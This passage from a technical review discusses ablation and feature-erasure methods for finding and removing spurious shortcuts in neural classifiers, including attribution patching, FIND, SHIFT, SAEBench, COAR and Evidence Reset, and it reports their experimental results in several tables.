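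Layers also counteract each other in an intact network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something similar in its place, especially early in the network.

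They suggest that a layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, some layers routinely add wrong information that does no harm in the intact model. The effect of removing one layer would then depend partly on the next layer.

### Estimating removals with gradients

Measuring the effect of removing each part takes one run per part for each prompt. That is manageable for 600 heads but not for individual neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

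Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing the activity of one part of a network with its activity on a second prompt, without making the replacement. It multiplies the difference between the two activities by the gradient of the log loss. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every part at once. If the replacement value is zero, the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

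Michel and colleagues had used a similar estimate to decide which heads to remove first. They multiplied each head's output by the gradient of the loss, then took the absolute value before averaging over examples so that positive and negative effects wouldn't cancel. This ranking worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. They could then remove about 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of BERT's without a noticeable drop in performance.

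Both methods use absolute values because they are meant to find parts that matter. Error analysis has to keep the sign, as it does when erasing words.

One reason the estimates can miss important parts is saturation in the attention weights. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, the gradient is close to zero, even if a large change to the head's query-key comparisons would shift the weight to other tokens. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

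The gradient shortcut can also underestimate a head's effect because of cancellation, which is more likely when later layers compensate for the head's removal. Suppose removing a head directly lowers the correct answer's score by 10 and later layers restore 9, so the true effect is a drop of 1. If the gradient overestimates the restored part by 11 percent, the estimated effect is almost zero. In one 12-billion-parameter model, two of the neurons whose effects the shortcut most badly underestimated had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

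To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Because this average has no sign, an analyst can use it to shortlist neurons but not to tell whether removing one would help.

They recommend running the exact experiment on the highest-ranked parts to find any whose effects the shortcut overestimated. To check for parts the shortcut missed, which are harder to find, they replace random groups of the remaining parts and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. The shortcut is less suited to whole layers, because removing one is a large change and a linear estimate may be poor. But testing every layer exactly in a 36-layer model takes only 36 runs per prompt.

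## Removing suspected features and testing on new data

Even when researchers measure a gain from erasure on new examples, as Nguyen and colleagues did with attention heads, those examples usually resemble the ones they used to find the gain. Such examples are a poor test for a spurious feature, because removing the feature should usually make the network slightly worse on familiar data.

A better test uses data where the shortcut no longer holds. In the earlier averaging example, erasing a shortcut that worked on 90 of 100 examples raised the average log loss by 0.25. If the shortcut worked on only 50 of 100 new examples, erasing it would lower the average log loss by 0.75. We should expect removing a spurious feature to raise the loss a little on the original data and lower it by more on the shifted data.

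Removing a misread word like "bonehead" shouldn't produce this pattern, because the word is useful evidence in new reviews too. The test also helps detect a lucky choice of feature, which is unlikely to keep working on the new data if the analyst made it without looking at that data. It also helps detect a network that has only become less confident, because lower confidence alone won't produce more correct answers.

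### Judging features by their word clouds

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked people to choose which parts of a text classifier to remove. They used convolutional networks with only 30 filters, each covering two, three or four words at a time. The last layer classifies the text from the filters' strongest responses, 30 numbers that they call features. Their method has four steps:

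1. Collect the phrases in the training texts that triggered each feature, and display them as a word cloud with stronger triggers in larger type.
2. Ask ten crowd workers which class, if any, the word cloud suggests.
3. If the majority's answer differs from the class that the network uses the feature to support, disable the feature by fixing its weights in the last layer at zero.
4. Retrain the last layer on the original training texts, leaving the filters as they are.

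In the clearest experiment, the networks learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, the forum collection in which Arras and colleagues found names acting as shortcuts. The crowd disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then tested the networks on more forum posts and on web pages about the same two subjects. They measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each class and then averages the scores (1 is perfect).

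Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on forum posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages, as we would expect from removing a shortcut. Many of the networks' strongest signs of atheism had been people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider", which don't help classify the web pages.

They don't report the effect of disabling 14 random features, but another of their experiments makes it less likely that removing features helps regardless of which ones are removed. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, had the crowd rate all 30 features, and disabled ten at a time. Macro F1 was 0.732 with all the features, 0.676 without the ten best-rated, 0.710 without the middle ten, and 0.743 without the ten worst-rated. The gain from removing the worst ten is too small to mean much, since scores varied by about 0.04 between training runs. On product reviews, removing the ten worst-rated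 features lowered the score slightly.

The method had less effect when the shortcut was less obvious. In networks trained on reviews of clothing, the crowd disabled six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old". Such phrases are common in positive reviews because parents write things like "my 3 year old son loves this". Disabling all six lowered macro F1 from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing and raised it from 0.695 to 0.701 on music. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because most of the features were already relevant.

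### When the crowd made a bias worse

The same researchers tried to reduce gender bias in two kinds of classifier. One read short biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse. The other detected abusive language, using a dataset in which texts about women are often labelled abusive. They told the crowd not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class. They also had one annotator apply a stricter rule, disabling every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word.

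To measure bias, they compared the error rate on texts that mention men, and on texts that mention women, with the overall error rate, and added the two differences. Zero would mean no bias:

| Measure | Original | Crowd's choices | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, bias in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies, bias in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Biographies, macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
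| Abusive language, bias in false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive language, bias in false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Abusive language, macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The crowd's choices reduced bias in the biography classifiers but increased it in the abuse classifiers. Many features in the abuse classifiers responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The crowd kept these features because the phrases are abusive. Retraining on the same biased data may then have increased the bias by giving these features more weight, though the researchers didn't test this.

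The stricter rule reduced both kinds of bias, but it removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered macro F1 by 4 points. When a feature combines a shortcut with real evidence, the analyst must either lose the evidence or keep the shortcut.

The method also worked less well on bidirectional LSTMs. In the restaurant experiment, disabling the middle-rated units reduced performance more than disabling the best-rated ones, so the word clouds probably gave people a poor idea of what the units did. Disabling any 20 of the 30 units lowered macro F1 by less than 5 points, which suggests that the units shared much of the same information.

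### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a way to get units that are easier to judge. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's hidden numbers from a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry in the long list is a feature, and each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of hidden numbers. The autoencoder approximates a list of hidden numbers x as

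x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

where f₁ is the strength of the first feature, v₁ is its direction and b is a constant. Setting f₁ to zero erases the feature by subtracting f₁v₁ from the hidden numbers.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for a language model with 70 million parameters, making the long lists 64 times as long as the originals. Machine-learning researchers then rated how interpretable the parts of a classifier built on this model were, from 0 to 100. The autoencoder features averaged 81.5 and ordinary neurons 36.0, though other people might find the features harder to interpret. The autoencoders miss between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in the hidden numbers, and anything in that remainder stays in the network after an erasure.

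### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT, which they tried on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could reach perfect accuracy there by learning gender alone. They tested the classifier on balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

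To find the features that mattered, they estimated how much erasing each one would change the log loss on the training data. They approximated this plain difference, S′ − S, with gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. Using several points reduces the saturation problem because some of them are likely to lie outside the flat region. The search found 67 features with large effects.

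The researchers then read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and looked at which words the feature made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to words like "nurse" and "RN".

The table gives accuracy on the balanced data, in percent. The "gender" column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50 is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier got right least often:

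| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons erased, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier given only similarity to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features erased, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT: 55 features erased, chosen by the researchers | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
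| SHIFT, then last layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Erasing the 55 features raised accuracy by 26.6 points. Retraining the last layer on the original, fully confounded data then made the classifier as accurate as one trained on balanced data. This retraining could have taught the classifier to use gender again, but the features that carried most of the information about gender had been erased.

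Like the watermarks in the image survey, these features would not have turned up in a search for beneficial erasures, because gender always agreed with the gold label in the training data. Marks and colleagues found them by looking for features with large effects and having a person judge their relevance.

They describe SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what those signals are. The experiment tests this only partly, because they built the shortcut into the data and knew it was gender. It also covers only one classifier and one pair of professions. The comparison with neurons is still fairly convincing, because removing neurons worked less well even though they used the balanced data and its gender labels to choose which ones to remove.

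### Replacing the human judge

Having a person read every feature takes time, and two later papers automated that step to compare autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Claude's agreement with human labels was 0.44 for features related to gender and 0.58 for features related to profession. It often failed to identify features related to a concept.

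They also tried a faster method that doesn't use a language model as a judge. They trained a simple classifier to predict the shortcut itself, such as gender, and erased the features that contributed most to its output. The autoencoders' scores under the two methods had a correlation of 0.81, so the faster method ranks them similarly.

The benchmark in Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), *SAEBench*, uses the version without a judge. It covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product categories, with the reviewer's sentiment as the shortcut. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the erasure achieves:

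score = (accuracy after erasure − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on the right label − accuracy before)

By this formula, the SHIFT result above would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders and tested them by erasing between 5 and 500 features. Their main comparison erased 20 because a person could still inspect that many. Making the autoencoder larger lowered the score for most designs. The team suspects that larger autoencoders split a concept like gender into many narrow features, so erasing 20 leaves more of it behind. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally scored higher as its size increased.

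An analyst might erase one narrow "female pronoun" feature, see little change and wrongly conclude that gender doesn't matter. The benchmark measures how well an autoencoder isolates a shortcut that someone has already labelled, not whether anyone could have discovered the shortcut from the features.

### Estimating effects from random ablations

All these methods ask which features look irrelevant. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start from the predictions instead. Their method, COAR, estimates how much each component of a network contributes to a given prediction, much as LIME does for words:

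1. Set a random 5 percent of the components to zero and run the network on the example.
2. Record the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. It is positive when the network is right.
3. Repeat this many times with different random sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from which components were missing. Each component's coefficient estimates what it adds to the margin.

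For ResNet-50, which has 22,720 filters, they used 100,000 random sets. They then predicted the margins after removing new random sets of the same size. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of removing each filter alone. The test removes filters in the same way as COAR, which gives COAR an advantage, but COAR also did better with sets of other sizes.

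### Correcting one mistake

To fix a mistake, Shah and colleagues compare each component's estimated contribution on the misclassified example with its contribution on a small random sample of other images. They remove the components that lower the margin most on the mistake relative to the sample. In one photograph, removing three filters corrected the network's classification of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard and hardly changed the average margin over all images.

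The other images whose margins changed most after the edit tended to look like the original, with pens or similar objects in them. Some margins rose and others fell, so the three filters seem to have specifically affected the classification of pen-like objects, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting it.

Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, one at a time. This makes the method useful for editing, but its success is weak evidence that the removed filters caused the errors, because the method uses the gold label to choose among about 2 trillion possible sets of three filters.

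The typical edit lowered accuracy on the training and validation sets by up to 0.2 percent, or 100 of the 50,000 validation images. An edit that fixes one mistake may therefore cause dozens of others, so the edited filters were probably useful overall.

### Correcting a whole group

The evidence is stronger when the edit has to work on many examples that didn't guide it. Waterbirds is a collection of bird photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Classifiers tend to learn the background and misclassify birds in the wrong setting. CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities, and classifiers do badly on groups that are rare in its training data. Shah and colleagues used only 20 training images from each group to decide which of the 22,720 filters to remove:

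| Dataset | Filters removed | Worst-group accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 210 | 64 | 83 |
| CelebA | 26 | 47 | 85 |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy did not fall. On CelebA, overall test accuracy fell by 5 percent, while the average over groups rose from 84 to 90 percent. We would again expect this trade-off from removing a shortcut, since overall accuracy is measured mostly on images where the shortcut works.

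In another experiment, they created the shortcut themselves by adding a blue square to half the airplane images in a training set. Adding the square to test images lowered the network's accuracy from 89 to 37 percent. They then used ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to choose 25 filters to remove. Removing them raised accuracy on the images with the square to 84 percent and changed accuracy on images without it by no more than 1 point.

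Their best test of transfer used CLIP, a network that matches images with text and can misclassify an object because of words in the photograph. It may, for example, classify a household object labeled "taxi" as a taxi. They chose which components to remove using images with text added by computer, and removing them raised accuracy on such images from 51 to 89 percent. Without further adjustment, the same removal raised accuracy on photographs of objects with real written labels from 54 to 86 percent. The components had evidently been responding to written words in general, not only to computer-generated text.

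Shah and colleagues acknowledge that setting values to zero pushes the network's later activity out of its normal range. This is less of a problem for these group results than for explaining a single prediction, because the edited network has to classify many new images correctly.

### Erasing a cue after it has spread

An analyst who knows where a misleading cue appears in an image could try to erase it at the corresponding positions inside the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found that this works only in the earlier layers. They used pairs of images that were identical except that one lacked the cue, such as the water behind a bird. In each test, they replaced one layer's activations at the cue's positions with those from the image without the cue, then ran the remaining layers.

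They measured the result as a fraction of the cue's full effect. If the cue adds 10 to the score of the predicted class and the replacement lowers that score by 8, the fraction is 0.8. The fraction starts near 1 because replacing the cue at the beginning is the same as removing it from the image. They considered the cue locked in when the fraction dropped below a threshold and stayed there for several layers.

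The experiments used a convolutional network and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where the type of car tends to match both the background and another object in the scene. Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93 percent of cases, typically 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network. By then, other positions contained information about the cue. In most cases, the difference between the two images had begun to spread to them well before the replacement stopped working.

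Some of this is bound to happen in a vision transformer that computes its answer from a separate summary token. Wang and Lu don't count that token as part of the cue's location, so replacing image patches after the last layer can't change the answer. The convolutional network has no such token and showed lock-in at similar depths, so the token can't be the whole explanation.

Erasing the background in a late layer may have no effect even if the background determined the answer, because the information has already moved elsewhere. The analyst would then get a false negative. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, as in the experiments on attention heads, but no compensation is needed here.

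### Choosing the layer for each image

Wang and Lu used this finding in a repair method called Evidence Reset. They left the classifier unchanged and trained two small additional networks. One chooses a layer for each image, before lock-in, and the other fills in the cue's positions with an estimate of what the hidden numbers would have been without it. These are the results in percent, averaged over the two types of classifier. "Cue matches" means images in which the shortcut gives the right answer:

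| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, cue matches | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, cue matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8 | 98.1 | 47.7 | 98.3 |
| Best existing remedy tested | 91.0 | 95.8 | 72.1 | 96.2 |
| Removing the cue from the image | 85.7 | 93.0 | 63.8 | 90.7 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4 | 96.9 | 73.9 | 96.1 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8 | 97.2 | 77.3 | 96.5 |

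Choosing the layer separately for each image added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars over the best fixed layer. Since everything else was the same, this is good evidence that the layer where the erasure is done matters.

The poor result for removing the cue from the image is harder to interpret. Wang and Lu take it to show that erasing a cue from the input is not equivalent to resetting its influence inside the network. But the reset network learns to imitate what happens when the cue is absent, so it shouldn't be able to beat a perfect removal. The edited images may have been unlike those the classifier was trained on. The reset network was also trained on the gold labels, so it could have improved the classification in other ways.

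Evidence Reset also requires someone to mark the cue's location in every image, including at test time, and to supply pairs of training images with and without the cue. It can therefore correct only for a shortcut that an analyst has already identified.

### Single features that hardly matter

Erasing one feature can also have little effect because the evidence is spread over many features. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a convolutional network that recognized 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 percent accuracy. Sharma then trained an autoencoder on the network's last set of hidden numbers, which form a 7 × 7 grid over the image. Eight of the autoencoder's features responded mainly to recognizable parts such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings.

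For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and compared erasing the feature with blurring the image around the patch:

| Erasure | Average drop in the correct class's raw score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature, at one grid position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature, at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blur over a 3 × 3 block around the patch | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blur over a random 3 × 3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |

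The first result is partly due to the network's design. The network averages the 49 positions immediately after this layer, so a change at one position changes the average by only 1/49 as much. But erasing a feature everywhere also had little effect. Sharma attributes this to the network recognizing an aircraft from many features at once, so that no single one is decisive. Blurring a block removes all the features in that part of the image together.

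This fits the SHIFT result, where the researchers erased 55 features as a group. It also means that a small effect from erasing one feature is poor evidence that the network ignores the corresponding part of the aircraft. The study covers only eight hand-picked features in one network, and none was a known shortcut, so it doesn't show how many features an analyst would have to erase to remove a shortcut.

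### Who decides what is spurious

The studies also differ in how they decide which parts to remove:

| Method | What determines the choice | What it requires besides the training data |
|---|---|---|
| FIND | Crowd workers or one annotator | People's judgments of 30 word clouds |
| SHIFT | Researchers reading each feature | An autoencoder and unlabelled text |
| *SAEBench* version of SHIFT | A classifier trained to predict the shortcut | An autoencoder and labels for the shortcut |
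| COAR, one mistake | The gain in the correct class's margin | The gold label of the mistake |
| COAR, groups | The estimated effect on the group doing badly | Group labels for 20 images per group |
| Evidence Reset | A known cue, marked in the image | Cue locations and images without the cue |

People can recognize a shortcut that nobody has labelled, but their judgment depends on what they are asked. Crowd workers correctly judged "these girls are terrible" to be abusive and kept it, but the bias increased. Labelling the shortcut makes the choice of what to remove repeatable, but limits the search to shortcuts that someone already suspects.

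Using labels to choose which features to remove isn't necessarily more accurate, either. In the profession classifier, removing features chosen by researchers gave the same overall accuracy as removing features chosen with gender labels, but the researchers' choice did 13 points better on the worst group. Some features that help predict gender may also help predict profession, and a ranking based on gender alone would remove them.

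An analyst can measure the gain in accuracy or margin without taking a view on what the task is. A gain on a single mistake is too easy to obtain to be very informative, as the COAR edits show. Improvement on a badly classified group is much more informative, but the analyst still has to define the group, which for Waterbirds requires knowing that the background matters.

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut before they started. The clothing reviews in FIND come closer to the usual situation, where an analyst has a working classifier and no specific shortcut in mind. People found a plausible shortcut in "my 3 year old", but removing it along with five other features raised macro F1 on music reviews by only 0.006.
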